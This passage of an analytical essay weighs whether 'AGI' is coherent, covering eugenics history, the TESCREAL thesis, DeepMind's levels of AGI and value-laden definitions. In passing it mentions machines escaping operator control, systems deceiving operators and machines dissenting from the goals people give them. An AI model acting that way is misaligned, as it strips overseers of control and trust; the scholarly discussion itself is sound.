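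Cave suggests several ways this history may affect thinking about AI. One is that people exaggerate the importance of intelligence. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in 2014 that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", but even Galton thought that great achievement also required zeal and hard work. Another is that a field that prizes brilliance may exclude people whom others do not expect to be brilliant. Cave cites an American study that found fewer women and fewer African Americans in the academic disciplines that most emphasize brilliance, including computer science.

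Cave also suggests that affluent white men have particular reason to fear a takeover by superintelligent machines. They have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears. He thinks this may explain the AI scholar Kate Crawford's observation that such men are the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence.

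Cave offers these links as hypotheses. At most, the last one explains why some people find the danger easy to imagine, and a fear with a discreditable cause can still be correct. Aristotle was also saying who ought to rule, whereas the safety researchers predict that greater intelligence would usually prevail in a conflict, an outcome most of them want to prevent. Their prediction could be wrong, but rejecting Aristotle's politics does not refute it.

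Cave does not think the history refutes the science of intelligence either. He writes that the ideological use of the concept "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he calls it quixotic to abandon the word "intelligence".

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres make a much stronger claim in *The TESCREAL bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

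Gebru and Torres begin their argument by dividing eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. The first wave began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children (positive eugenics) and stopping others from having them (negative eugenics). The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other new technologies made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. Its supporters present enhancement as a personal choice and deny any connection with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt that denial.

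Transhumanism connects the two waves of eugenics. It is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted it under that name in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres group it with six related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL.

| Ideology | Took shape | Central idea |
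|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Late 1980s, as a movement | Technology should carry people beyond their biological limits |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, with free markets leading the way |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will cause a sudden break in human history |
| Cosmism | 2010, in its modern form | Humans and their machine descendants should spread through the universe and remake it |
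| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions today |

Gebru and Torres say that these ideologies share four properties. They have common roots in transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them. They combine the promise of paradise with the threat of apocalypse. They contain discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. And they have great influence because very rich people support them.

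The most concrete evidence is about money. According to Globaia's guide to the paper, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became MIRI. DeepMind's founders secured Thiel's backing after the institute's 2010 conference. Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

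This is good evidence that people with these ideas founded and funded several of the companies trying to build AGI, but weaker evidence that the ideas drive the race today. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and a company could want a share of such a product for commercial reasons alone. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold the TESCREAL views, but they maintain that the ideologies still drive the race.

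The evidence about attitudes is mostly examples. Torres found messages from 1996 on an Extropian mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote one of them, apologised for it in 2023. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system in which people could earn points only for an IQ above 120. These examples make the charge of a preoccupation with IQ hard to dismiss, but it would take something like a survey to show how common racist or ableist attitudes are among the many thousands of people in these groups.

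*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to AI safety and argues that the promised utopia claims to liberate all of humanity but has no place for Black and marginalised people. The thesis has also changed a little. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopaedia entry by Torres, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics. The Russian Cosmists hoped to conquer death and settle other worlds, ambitions that recur in the TESCREAL bundle and did not depend on ranking people by intelligence. So even on Torres's account, a person could come to hope for a superhuman future without drawing on Galton's ideas.

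### Is there one TESCREAL ideology?

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the label "TESCREAL" describes something real. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI would wipe out humanity and wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Their disagreement depends on shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. Outsiders may need a name for these shared assumptions, but it would be a mistake to treat everyone who holds them as one party. For example, many effective altruists worry about AI but do not accept transhumanism.

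Gebru and Torres reply that the hope of paradise and the fear of doom belong to the same ideology, because both assume that AGI would be immensely powerful and both have led people to build it. The founding of OpenAI partly supports them, since Musk feared AGI but still helped fund a company that would pursue it. But if wanting to build AGI and wanting to ban it both count as signs of the ideology, we can't predict much about what someone will do from knowing that they hold it.

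Brennan also argues that much of the disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI could kill everyone within thirty years, regardless of their views on the far future.

Brennan's essay does not discuss the link to eugenics, but *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) does. In it, the sociologist James Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh reply to earlier versions of the thesis. They accuse its supporters of reasoning like conspiracy theorists by treating shared acquaintances and funders as proof of a shared plan. They also object that the thesis ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology would transform human life. Hughes used to run the World Transhumanist Association, so he was defending his own movement.

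Huxley's career gives some support to their objection. He led a eugenics society, but he also co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi ideas about race. Tracing transhumanism to Huxley therefore does not show which of his ideas transhumanists inherited.

The main disagreement is about what was wrong with eugenics. If the wrong was coercion, Virginia's sterilization of Carrie Buck has little in common with an adult's wish for a longer life or a better memory. Many disability advocates think the wrong was ranking people by the supposed quality of their minds and bodies. On their view, replacing the state's orders with private choices does not remove the wrong, because thousands of free choices can still express the belief that some lives are not worth having. Neither view gives a reason to think that a machine with very broad abilities is impossible or incoherent.

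### The definition in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Critics have found one direct textual link between the politics of IQ and a famous paper about AGI. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which reported early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper used a definition of intelligence that 52 academics had endorsed in 1994. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience.

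The definition is the first of 25 points in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson organised and the *Wall Street Journal* printed during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. In that book, Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray linked social class to IQ and suggested that differences between racial groups were partly genetic. Gottfredson wanted to correct what she considered false claims by the book's critics.

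Several of the statement's points are about race. It says that intelligence tests are not biased against Black Americans, and that Black Americans' scores centre on about 85 and white Americans' on about 100. It says that there is no definitive explanation for the difference, that most experts believe environment plays a part, and that "genetics could be involved too". It also says that there is no persuasive evidence that the gap is closing, and that the research neither dictates nor rules out any social policy.

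Gottfredson had invited 131 people, and 100 replied in time. Of the 48 who refused to sign, seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream and eleven said they did not know whether it did. At least fourteen seemed to agree with its content but disliked its form or feared the consequences of signing. Four rejected the concept of general intelligence. Those who signed included Carroll and Cattell, whose names are in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, as well as Jensen and Eysenck.

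Critics attacked both the signatories and the content. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, considered only ten of the signatories experts in measurement. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, reported that twenty had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation established in 1937 to support research on heredity and eugenics. Psychologists also harshly criticized the book that the statement defended. Robert Sternberg of Yale said at a 1995 meeting that it would not have passed peer review (Education Week, 1995).

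Gottfredson's statement was more open to a genetic explanation of the IQ gap between Black and white Americans than the evidence justified. A task force of the American Psychological Association, three of whose eleven members had signed the statement, reported in 1996 that nobody knew what caused the gap and that a genetic explanation had no direct support. In 2006 William Dickens and James Flynn estimated that Black Americans had gained between four and seven IQ points on white Americans since 1972, though Jensen and an ally disputed this. The statement's point about bias also relies on a narrow meaning of the word, that IQ scores predict equally well for all native-born, English-speaking Americans. But if bad schools lower both a child's test score and later grades, the score will predict the grades accurately without showing what the child could have done in a good school.

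Bubeck and colleagues dropped the citation from a later version of their paper. Their new definition, which they called informal, still centred on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Their experiments, which covered subjects such as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, did not need to change. The original citation was careless because it presented a statement written for a political controversy as a neutral consensus of psychologists. But the paper's evidence about GPT-4 did not depend on what the statement said about race.

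The 1994 definition had reached AI by 2007, when Legg and Hutter included it in their collection of definitions, along with one from *The Bell Curve*. Their own definition, which is about agents, goals and environments, owes little to either. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence "largely without reference to" the research on human testing. Most of their ideas therefore probably did not come from the testers.

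The most substantial inheritance from eugenics is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll checklist in *A Definition of AGI*, though critics mention it less often. Cattell was a eugenicist for most of his life, and warned in 1937 that Britain's intelligence was falling because less intelligent parents were having more children. A eugenicist's scientific work does therefore form part of a definition of AGI, but the definition borrows only a list of abilities. Hundreds of sets of test results support that list, and people who reject everything Cattell believed about breeding can check them.

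### When does an origin count against an idea?

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton introduced the idea of correlation in 1888, and Karl Pearson, who gave it its modern mathematical form, became a professor of eugenics. If an origin in eugenics discredited an idea, it would discredit correlation, and with it both Spearman's argument for g and Thomson's argument against Spearman.

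The source of a belief can still matter when it was the only reason to hold the belief. Suppose Maria thinks a restaurant's kitchen is dirty only because her cousin told her so, and then learns that her cousin owns the restaurant across the street. The kitchen may still be dirty, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. If a health inspector then finds mice, she has a new reason that doesn't depend on her cousin's motives.

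Racial rankings of intelligence are untrustworthy because the men who produced them expected the results they found, and Brigham explained away the evidence against his rankings until he gave them up. The correlations among mental tests are more trustworthy, because researchers who reject a single general ability have found them too. The idea of a machine that can do most kinds of mental work never depended on the testers. Gubrud defined it by the military and industrial jobs in which a machine could replace people.

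The critics' best answer is that the problem lies in how people define and test intelligence now, and that the history shows the harm this can do. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that ethical values enter this work at several points. Someone has to choose which tasks belong in a test and what its scores should predict. Psychologists often judge a test by whether it predicts outcomes "that people deem important", and people disagree about what is important. A popular test then influences later research, which makes the test harder to replace. Defining intelligence as g does not avoid these choices, because researchers must still decide how to divide up the narrower abilities and why the measurement is worth making.

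When Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, they removed some items on which boys and girls scored very differently, because they thought those items were probably unfair. Testers had usually treated differences between races as facts about the people who took the test, rather than as faults in it. Either policy could be defended, but testers could not choose between them from the data alone.

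This answer avoids the genetic fallacy and gives AI researchers a good reason to examine the tests they borrow, but it does not show that general intelligence is incoherent. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li consider a value-free test neither possible nor desirable. They want researchers to think about the values in their tests and write them down, not to stop measuring.

Critics of AI safety sometimes treat these issues as one. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI ethics researchers argue that the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human intentions. Evidence of racism among the people doing this work would bear on their moral legitimacy and on whether anyone should trust them to decide what a safe machine is. Whether a particular machine could escape its operators' control is a separate question, which other people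 can investigate.

Some writing about AI repeats a mistake of the eugenicists, who ranked people on a single scale and assumed that a higher place on it meant a better mind in every important respect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, placed a mouse, a village idiot, Einstein and a future AI along one line. He meant to show that the gap between the two humans is small, but the picture requires a single quantity that all four have in some amount. Definitions that list separate abilities do not require such a quantity, and neither does a forecast that machines will take over a certain range of jobs. Where writers do rely on the single line, the strongest evidence against it is the statistical and practical evidence that a mind can be strong in one ability and weak in another, which does not depend on the history of eugenics.

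## Do the definitions of AGI agree, and are they free of values?

A definition of AGI must say which abilities count and how much of each is enough. Definitions differ on both points, as we saw in the example of the machine in the kitchen. Many critics believe that more evidence about machines will not settle these differences, because they come from disagreements about what is worth doing. Their argument starts from the claim that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates.

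### Intelligence and health

Health is a thick concept too. A patient's blood pressure reading does not depend on the nurse's values, but calling it unhealthy adds a judgement that strokes are bad and that a higher risk of one matters. This judgement is easy to miss because almost everybody shares it. It is easier to see with deafness. An audiologist can measure hearing loss exactly, but many deaf people who use sign language do not think anything is wrong with them, and a more accurate hearing test would not settle whether they are right.

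In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that anyone who calls an action intelligent is both describing it and approving of it. A chess player who gives up a queen to win seems intelligent, but one who knocks over the board to avoid losing does not, unless the observer thinks that only avoiding defeat mattered. AGI is also a technology, so anyone who defines it as a goal is deciding what is worth building.

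*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and treats general intelligence as an evaluation of how a system behaves in a situation, not as a property of the system. On this view, the imagined machine would be intelligent at its desk and unintelligent in the kitchen, even if nothing inside it changed.

Choosing a definition of AGI involves values, so no experiment can show which definition is correct. But once someone has chosen a definition, whether a machine meets it can still be a question of fact, like whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140.

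### Eight choices behind a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify definitions of AGI, and of the older goal of human-level AI, by the choices behind them. They regard many of the differences between these definitions as matters of emphasis rather than outright contradictions.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether to measure it by money. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a narrower test in 2023, which is whether a machine given $100,000 can make $1 million within several months. By contrast, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) counts any task that people value, including for social or artistic reasons. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's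 *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Under a definition based on paid work, whether a machine counts as AGI can therefore change even if the machine doesn't. If a government started paying people to look after their elderly parents, the proportion of paid work that a computer program could do would fall, although the program would be no worse.

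Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot, while Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition. The critics think that whether a definition includes physical tasks influences which machines companies build and which ones they call intelligent.

Some definitions look at how a machine works and others only at what it achieves. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, which good behaviour alone would not prove. Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can accomplish, while *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) sets five conditions on its architecture. The paper accepts that intelligence is a thick concept and calls its own label "a flag planted in contested territory", but maintains that the five conditions are not evaluative. That may be right, since whether a machine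 has a certain component is a factual matter. But defining intelligence by components rather than results is still a choice, and investors who want a return usually prefer results.

Goertzel thinks AGI must be general, as the name suggests. Bostrom does not require generality for human-level intelligence or superintelligence, because a machine might match people's practical success with a very different set of abilities. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term spread, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, because it implied that researchers with narrower goals, such as teaching computers to play games, were wasting their time. Some of their work later helped the whole field.

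Most tests examine one system at a time. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, gives a system unfamiliar puzzles and measures how efficiently it learns. But a single program might fail at a task that a thousand copies could manage by checking one another's work. Bostrom also compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Blair Attard-Frost, a scholar of AI governance, treats intelligence as something that agents, their surroundings and the people measuring them produce together.

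Legg and Hutter's definition measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips. If it were good enough at this, it would be highly intelligent by their definition, even though the goal is worthless. The taxonomy in *Unsocial Intelligence* lists no existing definition that also requires good judgement about goals. The closest is probably Pennachin and Goertzel's description, quoted by the policy researcher Helen Toner, of a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask readers to imagine machines that could dissent from the goals people give them. Many safety researchers would see such dissent as the danger itself, so the two camps' values clearly differ here.

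Morris and colleagues insist that a definition must be measurable, but nobody knows how to measure the combined intelligence of humanity. This requirement is value-laden, because common measures mostly help large institutions, which use them to compare things and make decisions from a distance. A measure is also hard to give up once people have organised their work around it, as universities have around rankings.

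Finally, someone must choose which tasks a definition of AGI includes. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted that the models were bad at arithmetic and often got facts wrong. Marcus thinks that mathematical and logical reasoning is essential. The critics complain that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ranked translation and writing code above arithmetic without explaining why.

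These choices can produce opposite verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then applied them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on level, psychological profile or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones says that three of the best-known recent proposals describe three different quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity". One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems. Even if the verdicts changed, the conclusion that the definitions measure different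 things would stand, because definitions can measure different things and still give the same verdict.

Even people who use the same definition of AGI can disagree about whether a system meets it. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

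### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, made the main attempt to give people who define AGI differently a common language. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them.

The first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes, so a system need not be conscious or think as people do. The second is to require both generality and performance. The third is to focus on cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI does not require them.

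The fourth principle is to judge systems by their potential, so a system that could do a lawyer's work gets credit for that ability even if the law bars it from court. The fifth is ecological validity, which means testing systems on realistic tasks that people value, even when those tasks are hard to score. The sixth is to describe the path to AGI, not just a single endpoint.

The result is a grid. Performance runs from level 0 to level 5, and at each level a system can be narrow or general.

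| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
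| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues place several rival definitions on the grid. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at level 1, and say that many older ideas of AGI fit level 2 best and that OpenAI's definition is closer to level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could find from the grid that they mean different levels.

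A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so the level can depend on what "most" means. For example, if a system is tested on ten tasks, it might reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six, the 60th on two, and do no better than an unskilled person on the last two. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80%, the system is only Competent, because it reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks but the 90th on only six. If it means at least 90%, the system is Emerging, like ChatGPT in 2023. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, but they don't specify it. They also don't specify which tasks to include, and they propose no benchmark.

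A machine's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. From level 2 upwards, they are adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine that translates from Portuguese is compared only with people who know Portuguese. Burnell and colleagues' later paper instead uses adults with a secondary education. A clumsy translator would rank near the bottom of the first group but, in a country where few people speak Portuguese, near the top of the second.

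Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI agent acting alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. A hospital could buy an Expert system and use it only to answer doctors' questions. Morris and colleagues expect large job losses to become a likely risk at Expert level, while concerns about extreme risks, such as systems that deceive their operators, mostly arise at levels 4 and 5.

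### Does the grid still choose values?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that a common language cannot be as neutral as it sounds. The framework is meant to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress, but the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Somebody who worries mainly about human extinction would want a scale that distinguishes between very powerful systems. Somebody who worries about biased hiring software might want a scale that records who suffers from the software's mistakes, which a general scale of ability does not do at any level.

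They also find unstated values in the framework. Morris and colleagues criticise Suleyman's money-making test partly because a machine that pursued only profit might behave dangerously. That worry is sensible, but it assumes that a good definition must discourage dangerous behaviour, a requirement that is not among the six principles.

*Unsocial Intelligence* says the framework doesn't explain why it excludes physical tasks. That is too harsh on the current version, which says that most definitions concentrate on cognitive tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. But while the lag explains why a physical test would be hard to pass, it doesn't explain why passing one should matter less.

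Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineers' association. The scale runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car drives itself. SAE presented it as a way to simplify communication, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research by Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen, who found that it also promotes a single future for transport, in which experts gradually automate the car. A city that replaced most of its cars with trams would make no progress on the SAE scale, even if its residents preferred the trams. In the same way, a scale of AGI levels may make more general machines look like the natural direction for the whole field.

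Morris and colleagues partly answer this by not treating every step up the scale as an improvement. They say a level 0 car may remain the best choice for teaching a learner or for people who enjoy driving, and low autonomy may suit many uses of AI. Their answer does not address who should draw up the scale, and the critics note that the people most likely to suffer from AI have had little say in it.

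The critics are right that the grid depends on values, but these are more explicit than in most definitions, since the fifth principle refers directly to what people value. The grid's main achievement, which doesn't require neutrality, is to separate disagreements about breadth, skill and autonomy that the single word "AGI" had combined.

### Six traps for AI research

At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the one goal that guides the field. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

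| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | News stories repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test | Researchers described a model's ability to link objects with a wider scene as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat political or ethical choices as purely technical | Legg and Hutter offered a "universal" measure of intelligence |
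| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores for money and prestige, though the scores are poor guides to performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone hard decisions | Papers praise "generality" without saying whether they mean many tasks, many kinds of data or unfamiliar problems |
| Normalized exclusion | A small group sets goals that affect everyone | The media report that AI can replace experts without asking experts in the field |

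A clear case of the first trap came in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, test or threshold. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that AGI had arrived, but in a much weaker sense than Huang's. Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions".

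The paper gives good evidence that the six problems exist, but weaker evidence that AGI makes them worse. Researchers chased benchmark scores before AGI became fashionable, and would probably continue if the term disappeared. The paper does not compare researchers who pursue AGI with similar researchers who do not, which would be the most direct test.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a contested concept becomes a problem when people do not notice that they disagree about it. The disagreement itself may be useful. People disagree about what privacy is, for instance, which may let the concept adapt to new technology. Computer scientists have also learned that different mathematical definitions of fairness can be incompatible.

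The paper recommends that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in very specific terms. It also recommends that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and spread its computing power among them more evenly. Finally, it calls for including more people in choosing the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, the workers who label data and people the technology affects.

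Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the opposing view that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They concede that Google DeepMind's framework arguably reduces the illusion of consensus, and that a standard built around specific risks could make its values explicit. They cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed, but they give three reasons for preferring their own position.

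Their first reason is that even a better definition of AGI would conflict with their recommendations, because people often adopt AGI as a goal precisely to have one large, unifying aim. The second is that the word is now part of the wider culture, so however carefully researchers define it, other people can attach hopes of utopia or fears of disaster to it and use them to demand power and resources. The third is that technology should aim to benefit people, and researchers who pursue AGI tend to forget this.

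The first reason is an objection to making AGI the single goal of AI research, but not to one laboratory pursuing it among many others. The second is stronger, because a new definition would not change what the public understands by "AGI". The third offers a goal as vague as AGI, but the paper points out that there are established ways to check whether a tool meets the needs of patients or customers, and democratic ways to argue about what those needs are.

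The three recommendations are about what researchers should aim for. A safety researcher who wants nobody to build AGI could accept all of them and would still need a way to describe what to avoid.

### Vague goals and incoherent goals

Some safety researchers reply that a goal can be vague without being incoherent. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, compared pursuing AGI to driving toward the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York knows well enough where that is, and doesn't need to know whether a particular outlying town is part of it until they arrive.

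Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud", but thinks the term no longer indicates a direction. In the early 2000s every AI system was far from the cloud, so "AGI" usefully described a direction away from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. It also seemed likely that machines would improve smoothly and meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead their abilities turned out to be jagged, with systems doing very well at some things and poorly at others. Toner thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, where they meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

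Irving's comparison answers the complaint that AGI has no sharp boundary, since many useful concepts, such as "adult" and "mountain", have none either. It does not fully answer Aguilera Briones, who says that the definitions measure different things. Two drivers leaving New York for San Francisco and Los Angeles can share the road for a long way, but they are going to two different cities, not to one city with a vague boundary. The comparison does hold for extremely capable machines. A machine that could do every job better than anyone, including making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, would satisfy nearly every definition based only on results. The disagreement is mostly about less capable machines, which are the ones that exist now or may exist soon.

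The definition of AGI can also matter before anyone builds it if people have attached consequences to it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their agreement about profits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold at all (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect the effects of AI to depend on how it gradually spreads through society. If they are right, developing AGI in a laboratory would not change much by itself.

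Toner recommends naming the particular event that one expects to change the world, such as AI fully automating AI research or no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips. The critics' first recommendation is similar, but Toner wants to discuss very advanced AI more clearly, while the critics want to move the field's attention elsewhere.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that "general intelligence" refers to nothing real, so saying that the concept merely has fuzzy edges does not answer her objection. In October 2025 she compared it to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. The idea of phlogiston was not vague, but no such substance existed, and chemists explained burning better once they had discovered oxygen. Vallor thinks that richer scientific ideas can likewise explain whatever "general intelligence" once explained.

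The objection is strong against anyone who says that a machine succeeds *because* it has general intelligence, but much weaker against definitions by results. "Able to do most office jobs" describes what a machine can do without explaining why, so a better explanation cannot replace it. The title of 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a response to Vallor, suggests the same reply, but an economic term brings back the questions about whose work counts.

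### Can researchers pursue a value-laden goal?

One reply to the thick-concept argument also uses the example of health. Doctors disagree about where health ends and illness begins, and no measurement will settle the matter, but hospitals still set targets and can tell whether they have met them. Medicine's goals are therefore coherent even though they depend on values.

This reply refutes the claim that AGI cannot be a goal because its definition contains values, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not make that claim. They say that value-laden assumptions are not a flaw, and ask who should choose them. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who argue that when research on a thick concept affects the public, its values should come from a political process that includes everyone with a stake.

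Openness alone may not be enough. The paper's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports depend on many choices about what to include. Rich countries supply 89% of the government reviews of its summary for policymakers. Other governments and ordinary readers can see the choices, but many lack the specialist knowledge to work out the alternatives.

Patients, regulators and ethics committees all take part in medicine's disputes about values, even if medicine handles those disputes imperfectly. Definitions of AGI, however, come mostly from the companies that build the systems and from researchers close to them. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes auditing each definition to establish who wrote it, who gains from it, who can certify that a system meets it and who may revise it. If a company has an interest in a definition, a government has reason to check it before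 adopting it, though the definition may still be right.

### Did AGI arrive with language models?

Agüera y Arcas instead answers the doubts about generality by saying that AI is already general. He told Musser that predicting the next word well, though it sounds like a narrow task, requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He and Norvig based their 2023 claim on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

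In people, language and reasoning can be separate. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still play chess, do mathematics and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between the two, so people can ask them for an open-ended range of things. He treats skill as separate from generality, so in his view the models' mistakes do not make them less general.

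If he is right, his argument answers the claim that no machine could be general in any useful sense. It also specifies the kind of generality at issue, which is some of the work described as overdue under the "generality debt" trap. Morris and colleagues object that a model is not yet general enough if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. But their grid classes the same 2023 models as "Emerging AGI", so the disagreement is mainly about whether level 1 should be called AGI.

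Even with this argument, the definition depends on values, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had to decide that arithmetic mattered less than breadth. By September 2026, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Weak arithmetic is therefore no longer a good reason to deny that AI has become general. But Bach would require a machine that learns from far less text, and Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra still lacks a creative spark.

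In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd treats generality and capability as two continuous scales, and says that people may call a current model AGI if they want, since definitions exist to pick out important concepts. By that standard, Agüera y Arcas's definition picks out an important past event, when people could first ask one program for almost anything. But a goal the field reached several years ago cannot guide its research now. It also cannot be the event that worries safety researchers, most of whom are concerned about systems far more capable than the first chatbots.

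## Can any system be intelligent in general?

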